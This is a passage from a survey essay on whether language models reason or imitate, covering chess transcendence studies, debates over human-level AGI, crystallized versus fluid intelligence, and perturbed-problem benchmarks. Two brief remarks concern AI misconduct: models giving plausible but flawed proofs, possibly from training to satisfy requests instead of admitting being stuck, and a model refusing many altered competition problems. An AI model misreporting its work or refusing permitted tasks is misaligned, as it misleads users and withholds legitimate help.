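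Christiano also asked how a model's ability relates to its imitation of people. A model could predict directly how a news story will turn out, or it could write out a person's step-by-step thinking about the story to reach a prediction. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Christiano expected the second method to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out long reasoning before they answer, fit that expectation well.

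When a model carries out steps copied from human writing on new material, it is doing some reasoning, because the steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them. But the model may be unable to invent a step that people never wrote down.

Predicting human text well also doesn't guarantee writing well. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised an objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. When a model generates a long text, it continues from its own words, which differ slightly from anything in its training data. If it writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't, it continues as though the capture had happened, and the errors build up. Another reader replied that people make such mistakes too, but notice and fix them. The objection is weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning, which practise on their own output.

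### How an imitator can beat its teachers

A third reader asked how well a model would play chess if it had learned only from human games, and expected it to learn human chess and lose badly to a chess engine. In a similar experiment, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on games between weak players and found that it could beat all of them.

For example, suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders once, in a different position. A network then learns to predict their moves.

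| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Probability the network gives the best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Best move | Best move | Blunder | 67% |
| Position 2 | Best move | Blunder | Best move | 67% |
| Position 3 | Blunder | Best move | Best move | 67% |

Suppose a network learns to imitate players who each find the best move in two positions out of three, and no two players make the same mistake. If the network picks its moves at random according to its probabilities, it will also be right two times out of three, so perfect imitation brings no improvement. If it always picks the most probable move, it gets all three right, because this is in effect a vote among the players.

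A setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature 1, a program picks each move with the probability the network gives it. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when all the teachers face the same mix of situations, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot do better on average than the best of them. At a low temperature it can, if its most likely moves are better than the best teacher's.

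The researchers then trained small networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The training data contained only the written moves and results, not the board or the rules. One network was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500. For the network that learned from players rated 1000 or below, that is a gain of nearly 500 points. A player with that large a rating advantage can expect to score more than 90% of the points in a match. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder.

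The third network did not rise above its 1500 limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher rating limits. Voting removes errors that players make separately, but it can't supply an idea that most of them lack. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all fell for the same trap, the network would make the same mistake with more confidence.

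The chess result is in one respect more impressive than the voting explanation suggests. After about fifteen moves, almost every position in the data has occurred in only one game, so no group of players ever voted on it. The network has to estimate what players like these would do in a position that none of them faced, which takes some generalization. Still, Zhang and colleagues caution that their result is no evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert couldn't.

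*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025), which shares three authors with the chess study, looks for other ways an imitator can do better than its sources. The researchers made up facts about fictional people and places, so that the facts couldn't have appeared in their networks' pretraining data. They then simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, and used them to generate the training text.

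A model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, even though each expert knew only a random 20% of the facts and made up the rest. The true answer only has to be more common than each false one. On a given question, about 20 experts give the true answer, while the other 80 spread their mistakes over many alternatives.

Experts often share misconceptions about subjects outside their field, and then voting among them fails. A model can still outperform all of them if people write more about what they know. Lawyers, for example, write most of the text about law. In an experiment with this setup, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but a model that learned from enough of them came close to perfect accuracy. The model did better the more strictly the experts kept to their own subjects.

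The hardest case is a question that no single expert can answer. If one expert knows who employs a certain man and another knows which city that company is in, neither can say which city the man's employer is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples in which a single expert had combined two facts. On new questions that required combining facts from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common city. When the researchers let it write down the employer before naming the city, it was right more than 60% of the time.

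Writing down the intermediate step splits a question that nobody can answer into two questions that people can answer. So a model that has learned only from people can reach conclusions that none of them reached, and it reaches more of them when it works step by step. But this is a simple kind of combination, and the models had seen thousands of examples of it. Abreu and colleagues also note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", which means finding skills that none of the sources had.

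### Deductive and inductive closure

In his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski calls everything that follows from existing human knowledge its "deductive closure", a phrase he took from an audience member at an earlier debate. For example, if one paper shows that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another shows that a disease depends on that enzyme, the closure includes the idea of treating the disease with the drug, even if nobody has read both papers. Demski thinks a system that could reach all of the closure would surpass every human expert at questions that depend on expertise, and might already be dangerous.

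The "inductive closure" is larger because it adds the general rules that someone could infer from the known facts, then everything that follows from those rules, then further rules, and so on. Demski bases this on the experiment with the unnamed computer function.

Demski uses the two closures to explain why he expects progress to continue past the human level. He agrees that pretraining alone can't go beyond what people can produce in large amounts. Training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognize as good, and training with verifiable rewards raises it to what a program can check. He expects further techniques to get closer to the closures.

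Demski also has doubts, because when he asked models to prove new theorems, they usually gave a plausible proof with a basic error, most often assuming what they were supposed to prove. The errors persisted in newer versions but were harder to spot. He suspects that developers have trained the models to satisfy requests rather than report that they are stuck, in which case better training could fix the problem. He wrote this in 2025, and the First Proof results of 2026 show that newer models can sometimes answer research-level questions.

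Benson-Tilsen thought the function experiment missed the important part of forming a concept, for the reason given in the previous section. Demski had suggested that developers could fix one weakness after another. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would produce systems that do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative, so they still couldn't do much creative science.

The notion of a deductive closure also understates the difficulty of the problem, because the closure contains far more than anyone could search. The closure of the standard axioms of mathematics already includes every theorem that mathematicians will ever prove from them. If a proof has thirty steps with ten options at each, there are 10^30 sequences to try. Mathematicians cope by inventing concepts that turn many small steps into one. A model limited to existing concepts would therefore reach only a small part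 of the closure, even if it made no errors in logic.

Demski expects models to get past this limit. He argues that to keep improving at proofs, a model will eventually have to invent abstractions in its written working that suit the problem. Benson-Tilsen sees nothing in current methods that would produce concepts worth keeping. They could therefore agree about what lies in the closure and still disagree about how much of it a model can find.

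### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Demski was writing about what models might do next. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that models already have human-level intelligence. The four come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. In its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their starting definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do."

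Chen and colleagues don't require such a system to be perfect or to master every subject, since no person does either, or to think as people do, since that would exclude any other kind of mind. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment that tested this directly, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we can't demand the highest because very few people reach it.

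Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues argue that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, and should judge machines the same way. By that standard, a model that solves a new problem is more than a stochastic parrot. Critics also say that the models lack any picture of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

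Their argument treats behaviour as equally good evidence in both cases, and most of the replies attack that assumption. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, argues that a glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but wouldn't be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make objects that look like apples. Likewise, he argues, it isn't bias to ask for more evidence from a machine that engineers built to produce human-like text. His argument is close to Benson-Tilsen's broken inference.

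Maudlin also points out that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. The argument is less useful for judging actual models, which have far too few weights to store an answer to every possible conversation. They must produce many of their answers using somewhat general rules, though these could still be much narrower than the ones people use.

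Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), the longer version of a reply in *Nature*, try to show that the processes differ. In an experiment they describe, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts, even when the uncertainty was stated in the material.

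That evidence is useful because it concerns something other than the score. It shows that models handle uncertainty differently from people, but not that they can't reason, since overconfident people reason too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also rely on a list of weaknesses that goes out of date quickly. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but by the summer of 2026 AGI Friday judged a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 more productive than a week with a full-time junior software developer.

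In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that we know how language models work but don't fully know how human minds do. He argues that models predict tokens by statistical optimization, and that this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence.

This reply seems weak, because we can know how training lowers the penalty without knowing whether a given answer came from stored phrases or general rules. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful." Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that, at the level where a model is only a predictor of tokens, a person is only a predictor of sensations. If a person can be intelligent under that description, so can a model, though this doesn't show that the models are intelligent.

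Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want AGI to keep what they consider its original meaning, which includes performing reliably in new situations and pursuing goals without constant human help. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the terms meant the same thing. Someone could accept everything Chen and colleagues report about the models' behaviour and still doubt that the models can learn new things as people do.

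### People also learn from others

Defenders of language models also answer the charge of imitation by arguing that people get most of their abilities from others too. Almost everyone who uses calculus, for example, learned it from someone else. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its achievements mainly to culture accumulated over many generations, and much less to individual cleverness. He describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. The explorers lacked the local techniques for finding and preparing food, which no one person could have worked out in time.

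In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes. They did far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone demonstrate it. Children's main advantage over other apes at that age seems to be learning from others.

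These findings undermine any argument that a system lacks intelligence simply because its ideas came from people, since most human experts would also fail that test. The findings also make it less surprising that a system that absorbed so much of human culture became so capable.

But they don't show that models and children learn from others in the same way. The children in Herrmann's study needed to see a solution only briefly, and had to work out what the demonstrator was trying to do. A child who copies well is therefore already using an ability to learn from very little. People also built human culture without an older civilization's writings to learn from, so at least some of them must sometimes have had ideas they couldn't have copied.

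Children and models differ most in how much data they learn from. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by early adolescence, and a model such as Olmo 3 trains on tens of thousands of times as much text. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model learns about many more subjects than any child does and has no eyes or hands to learn with. Even so, a person who picks up a new concept from a few examples shows an ability to learn from little data that a model trained on thousands of examples of it does not show.

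Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage that Daily Nous readers discussed, that efficiency and intelligence are different. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the faster learner because they would expect that player to have more fluid intelligence.

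Demski once thought that language models needed so much data because their type of network can't represent concepts as people do. He changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that this is much worse than current models. Demski thinks a better-funded attempt could reach the level of GPT-4 or higher with the same amount of text, and that companies have used so much data mainly because it was the easiest way to make progress.

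## The view that models have some fluid intelligence and much more stored skill

Some people accept parts of both cases. They think language models reason about new problems, though less well than a person with similar skills, and make up the difference with a huge store of knowledge and practised methods.

### A scale from recall to reasoning

The 2026 post *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* takes this middle position. Its author once thought a machine that scored at human level on the SAT, the American college admissions test, would have to be AGI. Models then did very well on the SAT but stayed mediocre at many other tasks. The author now thinks training builds stored skill more readily than fluid intelligence, and that stored skill is enough for a surprising range of work.

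The author treats crystallized and fluid intelligence as the two ends of one scale, and doesn't think models are parrots. The crystallized end consists of shallow rules that work only in narrow circumstances. The fluid end is a reasoner who understands the world deeply and can invent tools and concepts for any problem. Arithmetic illustrates part of this scale. Remembering that 7 × 8 = 56 helps with one question, while long multiplication works for any two whole numbers. A pupil who sees that 19 × 21 is 20² − 1, and wonders where else the trick works, is on the way to algebra. The author suggests the number of tasks a pattern is useful for as one rough measure of its place on the scale.

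The author's evidence for general reasoning comes mostly from games and puzzles. Models play well at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, without special training. They also do well on the ARC puzzles, which they have presumably not seen before. Their chess has improved a lot since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training data has probably changed little. They also give better answers when they reason for longer, whereas a system that relied only on simple rules should stop improving after a few words.

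Much of this depends on guesses about the training data, which the author marks with "presumably" and "probably". For example, developers could have added chess problems to the later stages of training. One reader of the post pointed out that Google's Gemini 3 mentioned colours while working on ARC puzzles, although its input contained none. People see these puzzles as coloured grids, so the model was probably familiar with the format, even if those particular puzzles were not in its training data.

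On the other side, the author points out that the models' abilities are uneven. When Claude played a Pokémon game, it wrote itself bad notes and got stuck. Until recently, models given a familiar riddle with a crucial detail reversed often answered the original riddle. The author also thinks models are poor at noticing when they are wrong or unsure. But people fall for traps too, as the author says, and training may explain some of the overconfidence, since human raters may have rewarded answers that sounded sure.

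The author is tentative about what follows, and gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow AI progress.

### How stored skill and fresh reasoning feed each other

In *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) defines the two abilities in measurable terms. A system's crystallized intelligence is how well it performs with very little thinking, such as a single pass through a neural network. Its fluid intelligence is how much better it performs when it uses all the thinking available to it.

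AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has separate parts for stored skill and fluid intelligence. Its policy network learned from expert human games to suggest promising moves without looking ahead. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores what would happen after those moves. The search focuses on moves that the policy network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, and a second network estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches.

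Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%, and divides the remaining 10% among the other legal moves. The search then looks ahead and finds that A wins about 45% of the time and B about 70%, so the program plays B, whereas the policy network alone would have played A. But the search also needs the policy network to narrow the options, because a Go position often has more than 200 legal moves and trying them all several turns deep would take far too long.

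If developers then train the policy network on games in which the search chose B, the network will learn to suggest B immediately. The next search starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves. Cotton-Barratt calls this a knowledge production loop, in which thinking produces knowledge and the knowledge makes later thinking more effective. AlphaGo repeated the loop by playing against itself.

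Language models have a version of this loop, in which a model reasons at length about a problem and developers use the successful reasoning to train the same model or a smaller one. In March 2025, Cotton-Barratt thought that models were not yet on the verge of producing new knowledge that would be very helpful to civilization. They had a much broader space to search than AlphaGo did, and they lacked clear feedback. Mathematics often provides clear feedback, so the First Proof results of 2026 fit this explanation well.

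Under these definitions, a model's fluid intelligence can fall even as it gets better at answering questions both with and without reasoning. In an invented example, a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly immediately and 85% after long reasoning, so its fluid intelligence is 45 points. Developers then train it on its own successful reasoning. Now it answers 80% immediately and 90% after reasoning, so its fluid intelligence is 10 points. The figure drops partly because a score can't go above 100%, and partly because the training keeps turning reasoning into stored skill. A low figure could therefore mean that a model reasons badly or that it has already learned most of what it could work out by reasoning.

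The definitions also count any improvement from extra thinking, however laborious. The reader who noticed the colours estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning for each puzzle in the second ARC test, about half the length of the first Harry Potter book. People can mostly solve these puzzles at a glance. The reader took so much reasoning as a sign of brute force, but any gain from it is fluid intelligence by Cotton-Barratt's definition.

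Cotton-Barratt uses two imaginary systems to show how much fluid intelligence and stored knowledge could differ within a single system. One reasons about as well as a 2025 language model but has all the knowledge that civilization would gain in a few hundred more years. The other has more fluid intelligence than any human but only the knowledge people had in the year 600. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI could transform the world without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence, by working out many things at scale and storing the results.

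### Stored habits of exploring and checking

Another reader of the 2026 post agreed that models' intelligence is mostly crystallized, but suggested that they may store general habits of exploring and adapting to what they find. Varied training as an agent, in which a model takes many steps toward a goal, would be especially likely to produce such habits.

Suppose a model has to find the line that crashes an unfamiliar 1,000-line program. It may have learned to remove half of a program, see whether the crash still happens, and repeat this on the half that contains the fault. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one line. This method is a stored skill that contains nothing about this particular program, but it can find a fault that nobody has ever seen.

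Definitions of intelligence don't settle whether good habits of exploring, such as halving the possibilities, count as fluid intelligence. Cattell's crystallized habits belonged to a particular field, but halving also works for finding a broken bulb in a string of lights. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which these habits would improve. But his measure also controls for prior knowledge, and the habits are prior knowledge.

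It seems reasonable to count such habits as fluid intelligence to the extent that they help with problems unlike the ones that produced them. They would fail when a problem breaks their assumptions. For example, if the crash happens only when two distant lines are both present, removing either half of the code can make it disappear, so halving no longer locates the fault. A good programmer would notice the contradiction and think of another method. A model might have a stored method for this case too, and for many others, so its limits could be hard to find. But someone had to invent each of those methods, and having many of them doesn't show that the model could invent another.

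Some models lack even simple habits of this kind. In one of the patient tests that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to language models, the participant sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as matching colour or shape, and learns after each card only whether the choice was right. The rule changes without warning after several correct answers. Dropping any rule that has just failed helps a lot in this test. When the weaker models saw the cards as pictures, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had shown to be wrong.

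A third reader of the 2026 post noted that a system that can't remember its solution to a new problem has to solve it again every time. A person with modest fluid intelligence can work something out slowly once and rely on the result for years, but a model whose weights stay fixed after training loses what it worked out when the session ends, unless it kept notes.

### Why models' scores rise together

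To look for general intelligence, psychologists give many people many tests and extract a common factor, which is a weighted average of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, this factor accounts for a share of the differences equal to

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

A single general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores across cognitive tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.875 between benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found 66% for 591 models. The figure was 75% for the 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed.

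Differences in model size can produce a strong common factor in test scores, so such a factor is not enough to show a general reasoning ability. Suppose that size accounts for 80% of the variance between models on each of five tests, and that nothing else connects the tests. Any two tests will have a correlation of 0.8, and the common factor will account for (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84% of the total variance. Among models of the same size, the correlations would disappear. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate in a group of children aged four to sixteen because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

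Something like this appears to happen in real data. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores with some measurement error, and the dominant factor disappeared. The new model fitted the data better for its complexity than the standard analysis, and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a method based on scaling laws.

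Krakauer lists other possible causes of the correlations. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers try to improve their scores on popular benchmarks. Newer models also tend to beat older ones at everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations even if the abilities are largely unrelated.

None of this rules out a general ability. Older children reason better than younger ones, and bigger networks may reason better than smaller ones. But Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe their finding as general achievement, which is closer to crystallized than to fluid intelligence.

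In people, too, the tests most strongly related to the general factor are often tests of stored knowledge. *More than just 1 g* examines this puzzle. One proposed explanation, as in Cattell's investment theory, is that people with more fluid ability have used it to learn more. That explanation doesn't carry over easily to models, because a developer can add knowledge to a model just by adding text.

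Krakauer also followed the common factor over time, using four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

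The drop in the last row coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second factor may be emerging, which separates deep search for an answer from broad recall. Someone who holds the middle position would hope to see this, because it would mean that reasoning and stored knowledge can improve at different rates.

Four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even if their scores on the four tests were unrelated, the common factor would account for at least a third of the differences. The newer models also scored close to the maximum on some of the tests, and small differences between near-perfect scores are mostly noise.

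### Ability profiles

An alternative is to measure each broad ability separately, which can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AI system counts as AGI if it matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Krakauer notes that they based this definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and stored knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

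Haznitrama and colleagues' tests give a partial profile of ten models from 2025. They tested fluid intelligence with Raven's matrices, in which the participant works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. On a version made of letters and symbols, nine people scored 43% when they chose from eight options and 44% when they wrote the answer themselves. GPT-5 scored 54% with options and about 61% without them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% with options but only 39% without them.

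These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that models have very weak fluid intelligence. But people averaged 81% on the usual picture version, so the symbols may have made the task unnaturally hard for them, while models routinely work with strings of symbols. The models generally did worse with pictures. Like the box-searching test, this comparison may reflect how each participant takes in the puzzle more than how well it reasons.

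Two further results suggest that the picture version measures something that ordinary benchmarks measure poorly or not at all. Models' scores on it barely correlated with their average on eleven standard benchmarks (0.09), but correlated strongly with their scores on the second ARC test (0.87). The ARC comparison included only six models, so that correlation could easily change if a few more were added.

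Haznitrama and colleagues also switched off the written reasoning of four models, and the models' scores on the multiple-choice symbol puzzles went up. The researchers think long reasoning gave the models more chances to be misled by the wrong options. By Cotton-Barratt's definition, then, these models would have shown no fluid intelligence on a standard test of it, even if they got many of the puzzles right.

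### Objections from both sides

Critics can object that the middle position is too vague to test. Its defenders can attribute a model's success at a new task to the small amount of fluid intelligence they allow it, and its failure to a lack of stored skill. "Mostly crystallized" also has no unit, so two people could agree on every result and still place a model at different points on the scale.

The 2026 post partly answers this by proposing tests. One is a chess variant in which controlling the centre of the board, normally a good idea, is a mistake. Another is to remove a principle from a trained model and see whether the model can rederive it from more basic ones. If the removal was complete, success would be hard to attribute to stored knowledge.

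A scale is also easier to test with many problems at different distances from the training data than with a single hard one. In *Trapped in the Past?*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) designed such a test by sorting chess positions by how close they are to the training data. Suppose two models both choose a good move in 90% of familiar positions. If one also does so in 75% of the least familiar positions and the other in only 15%, the first relies less on stored patterns. This comparison requires the positions to be equally difficult, which chess engines can help check.

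People on both sides would say that the middle position concedes their main point. Someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues could say that once we accept that models reason about new problems at all, the rest is a matter of degree, and newer models keep improving. Benson-Tilsen could reply that he already allows models a little fluid intelligence. If most of their performance comes from stored skill, most of their progress may have come from it too, and that progress tells us little about how fast their fluid intelligence is growing.

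Both replies depend on that rate of growth. The best evidence would come from testing a series of models over several years on equally unfamiliar problems, and measuring their stored knowledge separately. Krakauer's table is a start, but all four of its tests were popular benchmarks that developers had good reason to train for.

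## Whether models still succeed when familiar problems are changed

Outsiders usually can't measure what the training data cover, but they can change a problem that the data almost certainly contain. A model that learned a general method should still handle the new version if it is no harder, but one that learned the answer, or a habit that suits only the usual wording, should do worse.

For example, in an old riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, and one father says there is one for each of them. The well-known answer is that there are only three people, a grandfather, his son and his grandson, because the man in the middle is both a father and a son. If they catch four fish instead, the obvious explanation is that there are four people. The well-known answer is then wrong, because three people with one fish each would leave one over.

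Someone who has memorized the answer will get the three-fish version right and the four-fish version wrong, while someone who doesn't know the riddle and misses the trick will do the reverse. The surest way to get both right is to work out the number of people from the number of fish.

### Arithmetic with new names and numbers

An early study of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), changed the rules of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 16 makes 42 instead of 41. GPT-4 and other models of the time could do some of the altered tasks, but they did much worse on them than on the usual versions.

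Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 school word problems from a widely used test called GSM8K and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Adding one irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) recounts.

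*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models on the new names and numbers and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With 100 original questions, a small drop can easily be chance, because a model that gets 90 right might well have got 87 or 93 on a similar set. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which make the arithmetic harder. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats tested. Three small models still did worse under at least one. The original conclusion about language models in general was therefore too strong.

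Newer models lose little accuracy on the same altered problems. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell from the original test by 0.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2.2 for its o3, but by 5.2 for GPT-5.1. Irrelevant material also does less harm than it used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, which starts from the same 100 problems, found that only one of its models, the small GPT-4o-mini, collapsed when such material was added.

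Singh and colleagues then rewrote the stories while keeping the calculation and the answer the same. The models' scores fell by 4.0 points on average, and by 8.3 points when the names and numbers were also changed. But some of the rewritten stories were harder. In one version of a shopping problem, the shopper has $11 left from $1,100, while in another the shopper has 1% left, so the solver first has to calculate the $11. The researchers had also filtered out many versions that looked easy, which lowered the average score.

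The clearest sign of memorization in these experiments came from faulty rewrites of the problems. In some, the numbers had changed so that the original answer no longer followed, yet models sometimes gave it anyway. Rewriting also lowered accuracy by about 5% on a popular set of puzzles from 2022, but not on a test from November 2025 that the models had had little chance to see. The two tests differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if part of the score on the older puzzles came from memory.

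On harder problems, the results vary more between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to the text of AIME competition problems. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by much more for models with downloadable weights. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, so that figure is poor evidence about its reasoning. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models had to predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 got 99% right on the original programs but did much worse on altered ones, while Gemini 3 Pro continued to do well.

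### Riddles without the trick

The usual method still works when a problem has only new names and numbers. The four-fish riddle is a different kind of test because the usual method gives the wrong answer. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change with 30 pairs, each consisting of a genuine riddle and an altered version with a plain answer. They gave every item to nine models ten times, and six items to each of 100 adults. They marked unexpected answers as correct if they made sense.

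To test which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers also gave them the first 40% of the words in each genuine riddle and asked for the rest.

| Solver | Genuine riddles reproduced almost word for word | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | – | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
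| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Models that could reproduce more of the riddles did better on the original versions. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. In about 91% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle still contained a trick. This is good evidence that many of the correct answers to the original riddles came from memory.

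But a model can remember a riddle without making the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered versions.

The comparison with people is uneven because most participants had probably never heard the riddles they got. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, and these made up only 8 of the 600 human answers. Someone who doesn't know the famous answer to the fishing riddle won't be tempted to give it when there are four fish. A fairer test would use people who know the riddles well and measure how often they miss the change and give the old answer.

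Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that it was reasonable for the models to assume a trick. Almost every text that sounds like a riddle has one, and a user who types an altered riddle may have misremembered the original. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular problem needed a trick. That seems right, but then the error lies in choosing a method, since it would be very surprising if a model that does well at competition mathematics couldn't match four people to four fish.

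The models also had little opportunity to check their answers. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, whereas the human participants had no time limit. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the experiment mostly measured crystallized intelligence, because it tested what the models do with very little thinking. It can't show how well they would do if they could reason at length, which is how people use them for most difficult work.

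A follow-up could separate the possible causes by varying how the altered riddles are run. If warning the models that some riddles have no trick restored their scores, the cause would be a learned expectation of a trick. If extended reasoning restored the scores without a warning, the models would have needed only more time to check. A model that still failed with both the warning and extended reasoning would probably lack the ability to solve the riddles.

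More reasoning doesn't always help, though. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 did about equally well on clean questions with and without its thinking mode, but typing errors in the questions lowered its score more in thinking mode, by about 15 points on average.

### Proofs in an unfamiliar notation

Removing the familiar content altogether also makes stored answers less useful. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks and about 3,000 problems. The problems are about letters with no meaning, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. For example, given "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", a solver can prove C by taking the two cases in turn. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that such problems require fluid intelligence.

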